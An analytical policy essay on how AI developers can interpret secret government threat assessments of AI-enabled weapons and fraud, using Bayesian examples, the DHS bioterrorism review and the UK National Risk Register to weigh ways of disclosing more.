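The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman (2001) disagreed in *Experts*, arguing that a patient who can't follow a doctor's reasoning may still have good reasons to think the doctor reasons well. He listed five kinds of evidence a layperson could use to choose between two experts, and a public threat summary offers a little of each.

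| Kind of evidence | What a public summary usually offers |
|---|---|
| Arguments, and how well each expert answers the other | Conclusions with few arguments, and no exchange with critics |
| Agreement from other experts | Several texts with similar wording, but no sign of whether the writers worked separately |
| Ratings by people who can judge the expert | The agency's reputation, and occasionally a review by auditors or a legislature |
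| Interests and biases | The publisher's name, from which readers can guess at motives |
| Track record | Some forecasts that readers can check later |

Goldman thought track records might be the best of the five. His example is a solar eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130. Only someone with special knowledge can predict it now, but on the day anyone there will be able to see whether the prediction was right. Some AI threat forecasts can be checked in the same way. A 2023 British assessment said it was unlikely that generative AI would fully automate hacking by 2025, and readers can now judge that for themselves. But many forecasts are too vague to score, such as the forecast that scams would become "more sophisticated". It also takes many forecasts to build a record. If analysts call 20 events "likely" and about 65% of such events happen, about 13 of the 20 should happen. If the events really had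 only even odds, 13 or more would still happen about 13% of the time.

A good record on one subject may not carry over to another. *From Unreliable Sources*, a critique of how intelligence services grade their informants, notes that an adversary can supply a stream of true but trivial reports before one damaging lie. Even without deception, an agency's record of being right about email fraud is little evidence of its judgement about nerve agents, where there are very few cases to test it.

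Governments can also hide their failures. *Secrecy, Security and Self-Government*, a talk published by The Century Foundation, reports that American searchers found no weapons at any of the 90 top suspected sites in Iraq. The details of the search at site 26, including its date and the site's place on the list, were classified Secret.

An agency's interests are easy to see but hard to weigh. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An official who warns of an attack that never comes will probably suffer less than one who stayed quiet before an attack that did, so official warnings may well lean towards alarm. A government that wants to attract AI investment has a motive to play threats down. The developer has a larger stake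 than either in concluding that its own model is safe, so it can't cite the agency's interests as a reason to prefer its own opinion.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that these are the right signs but doubts that outsiders can use them to settle a dispute. His strongest example is independence. Scientists constantly and properly rely on one another, and telling proper reliance from herding takes detailed knowledge of the field. He argues that people mostly use the signs to extend their trust from sources they already trust to new ones, which doesn't help someone who started out trusting the wrong sources.

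This objection applies only partly to AI companies, because they know little about violent groups but are experts on models. Scientists often judge a colleague by comparing the colleague's claims with what they already know, and a developer can do the same with the parts of an official text that concern AI. If officials write that chatbots can't yet do something the company's own model has already done, the company should trust their technical knowledge less, but it would still know nothing about the quality of their informants.

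Developers can also trust secret evidence too much. *The Secrecy Heuristic* reports three experiments on American foreign policy decisions. In one, participants gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. In another, participants rated documents that appeared to come from the State Department and the National Security Council better when they were secret. The experiments did not concern AI, but engineers are presumably as susceptible as anyone else. The TaoSecurity blogger, who trained as a military intelligence officer and had held a clearance since 1991, warned readers in *Daniel Ellsberg on Secrets* (2015) to beware of anyone who "claims superior knowledge only because their source is classified".

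### How far "likely" should move an estimate

An invented example shows how much depends on what the secret evidence is. After reading the open literature, a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that some group is seriously trying to make a certain toxin with AI's help. An agency then publishes a short summary calling this "likely", which means 55 to 75% on the British scale.

Suppose a developer puts the chance that a threat is real at 30%, which is odds of 3 to 7. If the agency has secret evidence, such as an informant's report, that is independent of the open literature and four times as likely if the threat is real as if it isn't, the developer multiplies the odds by four, to 12 to 7, or 63%. If the agency's analysts only restated published papers that the developer had already read, their text is equally likely whether or not the threat is real, and the estimate should stay at 30%.

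The public text reads the same in both cases. If the developer, having read it, thinks the two equally probable, its estimate should be the average, about 47%. ("Having read it" matters, because the wording may itself be a clue. A text that cites only published studies should make restatement look more probable.)

| Chance that the agency has independent evidence | Developer's estimate of the threat |
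|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 25% | 38% |
| 50% | 47% |
| 75% | 55% |
| 100% | 63% |

The strength of the secret evidence also matters. Evidence that is twice as probable if the threat is real would raise the developer's estimate from 30% to 46%, and evidence ten times as probable would raise it to 81%. But strength matters only if there is independent evidence. Whether there is any remains undisclosed, and that determines whether the official text should raise the estimate by 33 percentage points or not at all.

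Goldman gives a general proof. When a listener learns that a first expert believes a claim and that a second expert agrees, the combined weight of the two opinions is a product:

(chance the first believes it if true ÷ chance the first believes it if false) × (chance the second agrees if true ÷ chance the second agrees if false)

If the second expert is as likely to follow the first whether or not the claim is true, the second fraction equals one and their agreement adds no evidence. The same applies to official documents. If a second agency also called the toxin threat "likely" based on separate evidence of the same strength, the odds would rise to 48 to 7, or 87%. If the second agency had only read the first agency's text, the developer's estimate should stay at 63%.

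*When experts disagree* (2006) argues that this principle isn't true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Goldman himself allows that a second expert adds weight, even without new data, by examining the first one's reasons, looking for objections and finding answers to them. Intelligence analysts who read the same papers as the developer may interpret them better, because they know how such groups recruit and where they get their money. If that made them one and a half times as likely to reach their opinion when the threat is real as when it isn't, the developer's 30% should become 39%. The 30% is right only if the analysts contributed neither evidence nor judgement of their own.

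Vague wording also makes agreement between assessments weaker evidence. *From Unreliable Sources* gives the example of two unreliable people who have forgotten a seven-digit code, are each told to blurt out a number, and give the same one. The chance of a random match is one in ten million, so the number is almost certainly right unless something else put it into both their heads. With a single digit, the chance of a match would be one in ten. Similarly, two agencies that separately named the same stage of the same attack would give a developer much stronger evidence than two agencies that both say AI "could lower barriers", whose agreement tells the developer little. Editors who cut the detail from a threat assessment therefore also remove much of the value of comparing it with others.

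A security clearance would help a developer assess this evidence less than one might expect. Intelligence services commonly grade a human source's reliability from A to F and the credibility of the information from 1 to 6. Most sources reportedly get B2, which makes the information look valuable without making the grader look overconfident. A cleared employee might therefore find that everything in the classified file was graded B2, which would not help them tell stronger evidence from weaker.

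### When the hidden fact matters

The developer doesn't always need to know which case it is in. Suppose the toxin plot would cause $10 million of damage if real, and a safeguard would prevent all of it. The expected loss without the safeguard is $3 million at a 30% probability, $4.7 million at 47% and $6.3 million at 63%. At all three probabilities, a $1 million safeguard is worth buying and an $8 million one isn't. The information the agency is withholding would change the decision only if the safeguard's price were between $3 million and $6.3 million.

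If the safeguard costs $4 million, a developer that can't tell whether the agency merely restated open sources will buy it. If the agency revealed that it had, the developer would skip the safeguard and accept an expected loss of $3 million, saving $1 million. The agency has merely restated open sources in half of all cases, so a yes or no from it would be worth about half a million dollars to the developer.

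A developer can rely on a judgement whose evidence it cannot inspect when it would act the same way whatever that evidence turned out to be. This covers cheap precautions against ordinary crime. It also covers many precautions against mass-casualty weapons, since a plot that could kill thousands justifies expensive safeguards even if its probability is only 30%. With such weapons, though, the developer hardly needs an official assessment to know that it should worry, but it does need to know what to guard against.

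### What a probability leaves out

Even if the agency's evidence was independent and the developer's estimate is now 63%, the developer still has to choose a test. A group making a toxin has to find the relevant papers, plan the work, obtain materials and equipment, and work out what went wrong when the first batch fails. A model could be excellent at finding papers and useless at diagnosing a failed batch. The word "likely" doesn't identify the stage at which such groups fail, so the developer may spend months measuring help that nobody needs.

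The developer also has to choose a baseline. The same model might help a group far more than a search engine would, but no more than a freely downloadable open-weight model. The developer then has to decide what score should trigger safeguards, which depends on how many groups are trying. Suppose the model raises a group's chance of completing the whole job from 10% to 20%. On average, that means one more success a year if ten groups try each year, but one more a century if one group tries every ten years. The test result is the same in both cases, and the developer can't learn the number of groups by running more tests. Police and intelligence agencies may have a rough idea, but published assessments almost never include an estimate.

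### Four ways to use a public summary

The most modest approach is to use the summary to decide what to test. The developer doesn't have to judge whether the officials are right, because it will find out for itself what its model can do. The approach is inexpensive and fairly safe even when the officials are unreliable, since a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary test. But a company that tests only what the summary mentions will miss whatever officials left out. A developer that had used the British assessment of 2023 as a checklist would have had no test for attacks by hostile states. A vague summary can also give false reassurance. If the officials were worried about troubleshooting and the company tested only planning, it would mark as checked a danger it had never examined.

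Another approach is to treat the government's level of concern as a minimum for the developer's own. The best argument for this is that government analysts have probably read what the company has read and may know more, and that being too relaxed about a weapon is worse than being too careful. A minimum also restrains a company that has commercial reasons to play down a risk. The approach fails when officials are wrong. A reader who took the CIA's October 2002 white paper on Iraq as a minimum would have been certain that Iraq had chemical weapons, which it did not, and would have needed more than a year to learn otherwise. Agencies publish warnings more readily than they withdraw them, so the minimum will tend to rise over time.

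The same rule gives no protection where the government has published nothing. Companies may take the absence of a warning as a sign that there is nothing to worry about, which is a mistake if governments often keep quiet about real threats. If a government publicly warns of 40% of real threats and mistakenly warns of 10% of imaginary ones, a developer who thinks there is a 30% chance that a threat is real should lower that estimate only to 22% after hearing nothing. If the government warned of 95% of real threats, silence would lower the estimate to about 2%. Outsiders can only guess how often their government warns of real threats. When officials have told a body to stop publishing, as happened to the US testing centre in June 2026, its silence is not evidence either way.

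A government may also say nothing about a threat because its analysts have misjudged their evidence. *From Unreliable Sources* notes that in 1973 Israeli intelligence disregarded human sources who had warned of Egypt's plan to attack.

The developer can instead rebuild the threat model from open evidence and its own experiments. Outsiders can check every premise, and the method produces the step, the baseline and the score that official summaries lack. The developer may also lose less than it seems by not seeing the official findings, since US auditors found almost no likelihoods in the 17 unpublished infrastructure assessments they read. Open evidence can even correct official reassurance. The British assessors listed tacit knowledge (hands-on skill) among the barriers that would persist. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*,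 argue that safety assessments that rely on this barrier may create a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out the complex chemistry needed to make an explosive. One success doesn't show how many others failed, but it is a good reason to test the barrier.

The weakness of this approach is that the most relevant evidence is often secret or illegal to produce. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the research on general-purpose AI, noted in January 2025 that biological and chemical risk is hard to assess in full because many of the relevant studies are classified. The review summarised published work, so it couldn't fill that gap. According to the UK government's page for the review, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), 100 experts wrote it, with no industry or government influence over the content.

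The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), explains the problem more fully. Researchers who measure how much AI helps people make weapons, or who publish the results, risk breaking national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. They therefore often use harmless substitute tasks, such as synthesising a medicine or growing low-risk bacteria. Classification is a particular problem for data on states' use of AI, so a threat model built on public evidence will probably be weakest on the most capable attackers.

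The published experiments also age quickly. Early trials found that AI gave people little or no more help with weapons-related tasks than the internet did, and the differences were generally not statistically significant. A later trial of systems without the usual safeguards found substantial help. The early trials were small, used weaker models and may have had unrepresentative participants, so they would have falsely reassured a developer that relied on them a year later. In another study, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the experts on questions about troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures, but this doesn't show what a beginner could do with the model's answers.

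The last approach is to leave the judgement to government testers. Only they can, in principle, compare what a model does with what secret reports show attackers need. For nuclear weapons a company has little choice, which is why Anthropic relied on the Energy Department's indicators. But an institute that is good at testing models may know no more about terrorists than the company does. The company may also misread the result. If a model falls below the threshold on the classified US benchmark and so isn't "covered", its developer has learned something about the model's hacking ability but nothing about biology. The developer might still be tempted to present this as evidence that the model is safe overall. If the testers are overstretched or in a dispute with the company, it may get no answer at all.

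A developer can rely on government findings to different degrees for different threats. Open evidence is plentiful for email fraud, because police forces, banks and the developers themselves see thousands of cases, so a developer has little reason to defer to a two-page government summary. It makes sense to rely heavily on the government's assessment of nuclear weapons threats. Biological weapons are the hardest case, because attacks are too rare to study and the decisive experiments are mostly off limits. A sensible company would treat official warnings about biological weapons as a reason to test more and to keep inexpensive safeguards in place even when its own results look reassuring.

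### What developers say they rely on

The leading companies mostly build their threat models from evidence they can inspect. For cyber attacks, the Frontier Model Forum recommends drawing on expert surveys, workshops, exercises in which participants talk through a simulated attack, and past disasters as far back as the Morris worm of 1988. It lists threat intelligence, incident reports, security research and model tests among the things that should prompt an update, but gives no method for weighing an official judgement presented without its supporting evidence.

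The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining several tests to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because a single test is unlikely to be conclusive. It names five abilities as strong indicators: planning attacks, finding unknown software flaws, writing complex malware, gaining wider access inside a network, and attacking a well-defended target without human help. Each ability is judged by whether the model does significantly better than other available resources. This gives companies a list of abilities to test and a baseline to compare against, which official summaries seldom provide. However, companies have no agreed score, and the Forum admits that it is unclear which combination of evidence is enough.

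In 2025, three companies added safeguards against biological and chemical weapons risks before they had proof that their models required them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5-Thinking as "high capability" and switched on the matching safeguards as a precaution, although it lacked "definitive evidence". Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it couldn't rule out that further testing would show the model had reached the relevant threshold. Google DeepMind added safeguards after its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model set off an early warning for chemical and biological risk.

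These companies based their minimum level of concern on their own test results, so they didn't need to know what any government had seen. When the worry is unfounded, the approach does needless harm, because filters also block legitimate researchers. It is also hard to reverse. A company that adds safeguards because it can't rule out a danger will need to rule it out before removing them, and the law and secrecy keep it from getting the evidence to do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (October 2025) described the evidence on biological weapons as limited and contested, with many studies lacking peer review or independent replication. The 2026 edition added that developers report their results in varying detail, or withhold them as too sensitive, and that it is unclear whether current tests overstate or understate the risk.

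The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) rates the model's biological risk as "Limited". Its developer judged the model's contribution to biological weapons capability "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline", based on tests of knowledge, refusals, performance as an agent, and human uplift. For chemical weapons, the developer used a public set of questions and acknowledged that a high score demonstrates knowledge but not an ability to make or use a weapon.

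An open-weight baseline is attractive because anyone can inspect it. If attackers can already download an equally helpful model, the developer doesn't need an intelligence report to conclude that its own release changes little. But the baseline rises whenever someone releases a more helpful open model. If ten companies in turn each released an open model 7% more helpful than the last, each could truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they would have almost doubled the help available. A developer that measures only the difference from the baseline also never has to ask whether anyone is using such models to build weapons, which is the question that secret evidence is most likely to answer.

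## Ways to publish more without exposing sources or hazards

Only the government can add to a two-page public summary, and officials have several ways to do so without releasing the whole classified document. They have tried most of these on other subjects, such as encryption, bioterrorism and floods, and that experience gives some idea of which methods protect sources and which limit hazards.

### Public thresholds, secret tests

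For decades, US export-control rules have specified which products they cover, while officials have kept their assessment methods classified. For common encryption, the threshold is a key length of 56 bits. An exporter whose product uses longer keys can tell that the rules apply without knowing which codes the NSA can break.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, AI policy consultant De Mooy (2026) proposes the same arrangement for reviews under Executive Order 14409. The government would publish what triggers a review, either a list of abilities or an amount of computing power, and keep its hacking tests secret. A developer could then predict, before it finished training a model, whether officials would want to review it. De Mooy also wants yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long they took and what they decided. She would limit the decisions to five,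 from "proceed" to restriction under a named law. She argues that classification should protect technical findings and "not the existence, duration, or outcome of the process itself".

The arrangement suits hazardous test material because the tasks stay secret. It also usually exposes no sources, since a count of reviews contains no intelligence. But if officials set a threshold using secret knowledge of what a hostile state can't yet do, publishing it would reveal to that state roughly how much the agency knows about it.

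The analogy with encryption is limited because anyone can count the bits in a key, but nobody can determine a model's hacking ability from its specification. Regulators have therefore turned to computing power, which developers can measure and know in advance. The previous US federal threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, and the EU's AI Act uses a tenth of that. De Mooy points out that a company can arrange its training to stay under the threshold, that better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations, and that a little additional training can change what a model does without crossing the threshold. If algorithms halved the necessary computing every year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would need a quarter of that in 2026 and fall below the US threshold. De Mooy would use computing power only to decide which models to examine, and pair it with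 tests of dangerous abilities and checks for later changes.

Officials could also publish their criteria for deciding who gets early access to restricted models. De Mooy counts roughly 100 organisations with such access and no published rules for choosing them. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Such criteria seem unlikely to expose a source or hazard.

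### Outside reviewers who read the secret version

An agency can let outside experts read a secret assessment and publish their opinion of it. DHS did this in 2006, when it asked the National Research Council, then the research arm of the US National Academies, to review its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment. DHS had classified the assessment Secret, and it declassified portions so that the reviewers could publish, according to *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), whose five authors all sat on the review committee.

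The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by the number of deaths that DHS expected from terrorist attacks with each. DHS's contractor, the Battelle Memorial Institute, divided an attack into 17 stages, including the choice of a target, production, transport and detection. Experts estimated the probability of each possible outcome at each stage. The probability of a scenario was the product of the probabilities of its outcomes, and its risk was that probability multiplied by the deaths it would cause.

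The committee had attended two days of briefings in August 2006 but had not read the assessment when it wrote, in the National Research Council's *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements* (2007), that the method appeared "for the most part, to be consistent with well-accepted practice" in fields such as nuclear safety. After reading the full document, it found mathematical and statistical mistakes, undefined terms and models that needed data nobody had. In 2008 it recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected the faults.

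The most serious criticism was that the analysts had treated the terrorists' choices as chance events, like storms or reactor failures. Suppose an attack with agent A would kill 10,000 people, an attack with agent B would kill 9,000, and experts think terrorists would choose A nine times out of ten. The expected toll is 9,900. If the country buys a perfect vaccine against A and the analysts leave the probabilities unchanged, the expected toll falls to 900, and the vaccine seems to remove 91% of the risk. But terrorists who learn of the vaccine will switch to B and kill 9,000. A government that trusted the 91% figure could spend a great deal of money for very little benefit.

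In the assessment, DHS divided every result by a single constant so that the average risks of the 28 agents added up to one, and it didn't disclose the constant even to the reviewers. If two agents account for 60% and 40% of the risk, the expected deaths might be six and four, or 60,000 and 40,000. The committee wrote in *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2008 review, that it could neither recover the real figures nor verify the calculation. It guessed that DHS had meant well and wanted to soften "the stark nature" of its estimates. If so, DHS withheld the constant to avoid alarming people, not because of a source, a hazard or thin evidence.

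DHS received the draft review in January 2008 to check it for secrets, but its staff also wrote a technical rebuttal that rejected much of it. DHS (2008) accepted only one of the alleged mathematical errors and said it had no effect on the results. It also argued that intelligence analysts had already considered the terrorists' aims when they estimated the probabilities, and that the committee's alternative assumed terrorists always knew which attack would do most harm. A simpler analysis in the same assessment, which the committee had barely mentioned, confirmed 75% to 80% of the ranking. These objections are reasonable, but DHS was defending its own work, and the public couldn't check either side's claims against the full assessment.

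DHS and the committee even disagreed about when the reviewers had received the document. DHS's records showed that it sent copies to the chairman and another member on 16 October 2006, which DHS said was at least three months before the interim report. But the committee had issued that report electronically in November, so the reviewers had a few weeks with the document.

In its October 2008 *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, DHS promised to adopt every recommendation that was "credible, substantiated and actionable", but it would decide for itself which ones qualified. The effect on policy was modest. GAO found in *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) that DHS had directly used its assessments of such weapons in only 2 of 12 response plans. GAO later reported that DHS had continued the bioterrorism assessment and had updated its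 data on eight agents since 2010.

From the review, the public learned how the government calculated the risk, where the method failed and how sure the reviewers were, but not which agent ranked highest. To show what the main chart looked like, the reviewers drew one with fictitious data. This way of publishing more therefore works well for hazardous information. It was less useful for claims that rest on secret sources, because the committee checked how analysts had combined the evidence but treated the reliability of that evidence as outside its task.

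Their experience also suggests that briefings are a poor substitute for documents. The same experts judged the method acceptable after hearing the agency's account of it, but told the government to stop using it once they had read the text.

### A check on the classified AI benchmark

Liu's proposal would apply a similar check to the benchmark that the US created in 2026. The Director of the NSA both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models cross it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Liu wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. These are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure buildings, cleared staff and cyber security experience, and they don't depend on AI companies for money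 because their agreements restrict outside work. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. Liu concedes that another layer of review would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already hold defence contracts.

The centres would be independent of the developers but much less independent of the government, since the Pentagon pays them and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. They could still be critical. Parnell taught at the US Military Academy and another committee member at the Naval Postgraduate School, and both signed a harsh assessment of another department's work. But the National Research Council published its findings, and DHS had to respond publicly. If a research centre gave its criticism only to the NSA, the benchmark might improve, but developers and voters would have no more reason to trust it.

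### An open study that government commissions

A government can also pay for an assessment that uses no secret evidence. Executive Order 14110, which led to the Homeland Security report on CBRN threats, also called for a National Academies study of AI and biology. The Defense Department sponsored the study, which was published as *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). The committee examined AI tools for biological design and the data that train them, concentrating on infectious threats that could cause epidemics. It judged that these tools could help design simple things such as toxins but could not yet design an entirely new virus, partly because suitable training data did not exist.

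That finding is unusually helpful to developers because it identifies what would have to change. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), by a University of Virginia researcher, praises the committee for linking safeguards to specific developments rather than imposing blanket restrictions over hypothetical risks. For instance, if someone released a large dataset on which genetic changes make viruses spread more easily, governments and developers would reassess what the tools can do.

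An open study has no sources to protect, but it could still publish hazardous information, so the committee has to decide for itself what would help an attacker. It also can't include what only intelligence reveals, such as how many groups are trying to make a weapon and where they get stuck. This study concentrated on specialised tools, which leaves open how much an ordinary chatbot helps a beginner. Open studies also go out of date as quickly as secret ones. When the same researcher returned to the subject in *AI-Enabled Biological Design and the Risks of Synthetic Biology* (2026), he apologised for a two-month break during which a lot had happened.

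### The UK's public register of secret risks

The British government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment of the most serious dangers to the country, including floods, accidents, terrorism and cyber attacks, and publishes an external version, the National Risk Register. According to the *National Risk Register* website, a risk qualifies if it would have a substantial impact on safety, security or critical systems at a national level.

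The UK government's 2023 *National Risk Register* was the first based directly on the classified assessment. In the foreword, ministers described withheld information as the exception and explained that they made the change because government can't tackle these risks alone. Officials rate each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. The impact rating combines several kinds of damage, of which deaths are the easiest to compare.

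| Level | Chance of the scenario | Impact | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic | More than 1,000 |

The broad bands protect sources well. If officials put an attack at level 4, its planners can't tell whether the estimate came from an informer or from statistics on past attacks. The scenarios also avoid revealing hazards quite well, because they describe what happens to the victims and leave out how the attackers did it. In an earlier edition that The Stack reported on, officials described a cyber attack on the gas supply in which people died from lack of heating or medical treatment. Hospitals can use that description to plan, but it doesn't show hackers how to carry out the attack.

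Publishing a level instead of an exact probability loses precision. A 25% risk deserves five times as much spending as a 5% risk with the same damage, yet both can fall within level 4. The figures also apply to what officials call a reasonable worst-case scenario. An attack that killed ten people might be far more probable than the one in the register, and a developer couldn't work out its probability from the published level.

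The register covers AI less fully than floods because officials score sudden events but classify AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-running problem that doesn't fit the scale. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in February 2026 that the government covers AI in a separate analysis of chronic risks, and that the science and technology department has its own AI risk register, which includes scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July 2026, added cyber attacks on digital infrastructure, water and police systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. Developers can use these entries to see which targets worry the government, but the scores don't show how much AI contributes to each attack.

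Giving AI its own scored entries would be a fairly small step. Officials would have to choose specific events, such as "criminals use AI to disable a water company", and estimate the chance with and without the AI system. The difference between the two estimates would be a rough public measure of uplift. I suspect the estimates would be harder to produce than to declassify.

### Classified annexes and later release

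Putting only the sensitive part of a report in a secret annex works for both sources and hazards, and it lets readers know that more exists. An unclassified text can also show that material has been withheld without having an annex. The full proceedings of a National Academies workshop on bioterrorism are classified, but the published account, *Addressing Bioterrorism in a Changing Scientific and Security Context* (Berger, Moss and Shaw, 2023), is called an "abbreviated version" in its subtitle and acknowledges the classified one.

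If officials move the baseline, the confidence rating and the dissent into the annex, the public text can be as misleading as the Iraq white paper was. A simple safeguard is to list the annex's contents in general terms. "The annex identifies two groups and describes their methods" usually reveals very little, but unlike "The annex contains further discussion", it lets a developer know that the government has evidence about actors.

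An agency can also commit to publishing the rest later, either on a set date or after a particular event. It could release details of a software flaw once most users have patched it, and evidence from a seized laptop after the trial. When the period of a forecast ends, the agency could publish how the forecast turned out, even if the evidence stays secret, so that readers can judge the agency's track record. Governments have often released more only under pressure, as the White House did with the Iraq estimate and DHS did with its bioterrorism assessment.

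Later release suits expiring sources better than lasting hazards, and it may still come too late to help a developer.

### A statement of basis

The easiest method is for assessors to follow each main judgement with a two- or three-sentence statement of basis, covering how much of it rests on secret evidence, how many independent sources support it, how confident the assessors are and whether any agency disagrees.

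In the invented example of the criminal group Heron, the editors' cuts left the public with one sentence:

> Criminals are highly likely to use generative AI in fraud.

With a statement of basis, the sentence would become:

> Criminals are highly likely to use generative AI in fraud. We have moderate confidence in this judgment. We base it mainly on secret reporting about one group, from two sources collected separately. One agency doubts that AI mattered, because the group also succeeds without it.

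The 35 added words avoid every objection the agencies raised in the example. They name neither the gang nor the model and give no dates. Britain has many fraud gangs, so the members of Heron couldn't recognise themselves. The last sentence also restores the baseline.

A statement of basis would also distinguish the three invented originals that could lie behind the short public sentence.

| Invented original | Secret evidence | Independent sources | Confidence | Dissent |
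|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph on Heron | Most of it | Two, on one gang | Moderate | One agency |
| Police study | Most of it | Devices from 50 gangs | High | None |
| Analyst's argument | None | None | Low | None |

If an agency published a statement of basis, describing the kind of evidence behind a judgment, a developer would know most of what it needs to decide how far the agency's "likely" should move its own estimate. In 2023, for example, the UK government judged that digital risks were the most likely and would have the highest impact to 2025. With a statement of basis, companies would have known whether this ranking came from counts of crimes, intelligence on criminals' plans or the impressions of experts.

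Publishing a statement about the quality of the evidence works for both sources and hazards, because the statement contains neither a source's name nor instructions for causing harm. It also adds little work in the US, where ODNI's standards already require the classified version to describe analysts' sources and confidence.

Disclosing how much secret evidence supports a finding can sometimes help attackers, however. If only one group in the country is trying to make a certain toxin, that group would learn from the phrase "two sources on one group" that it has been penetrated twice. The assessors could then write "a small number of sources" or leave the number out. Admitting that an agency has no secret evidence may also encourage attackers, who learn that nobody is watching them. This hardly matters for fraud, because gangs already know the police can't watch them all. It might matter for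 weapons, and an agency could reasonably share that admission with developers in private.

Secret information tends to impress people, so the statement "based mainly on secret reporting" could make a weak judgement sound stronger. That is a good reason to print the confidence rating next to it, although officials who don't want trouble could write "moderate confidence" every time.

Outsiders can't check a statement of basis against the classified text, but a cleared auditor or research centre could do so for ten public judgements a year and publish the number that matched. The reviewer would only need to decide whether the public description was fair, not whether the intelligence was right.
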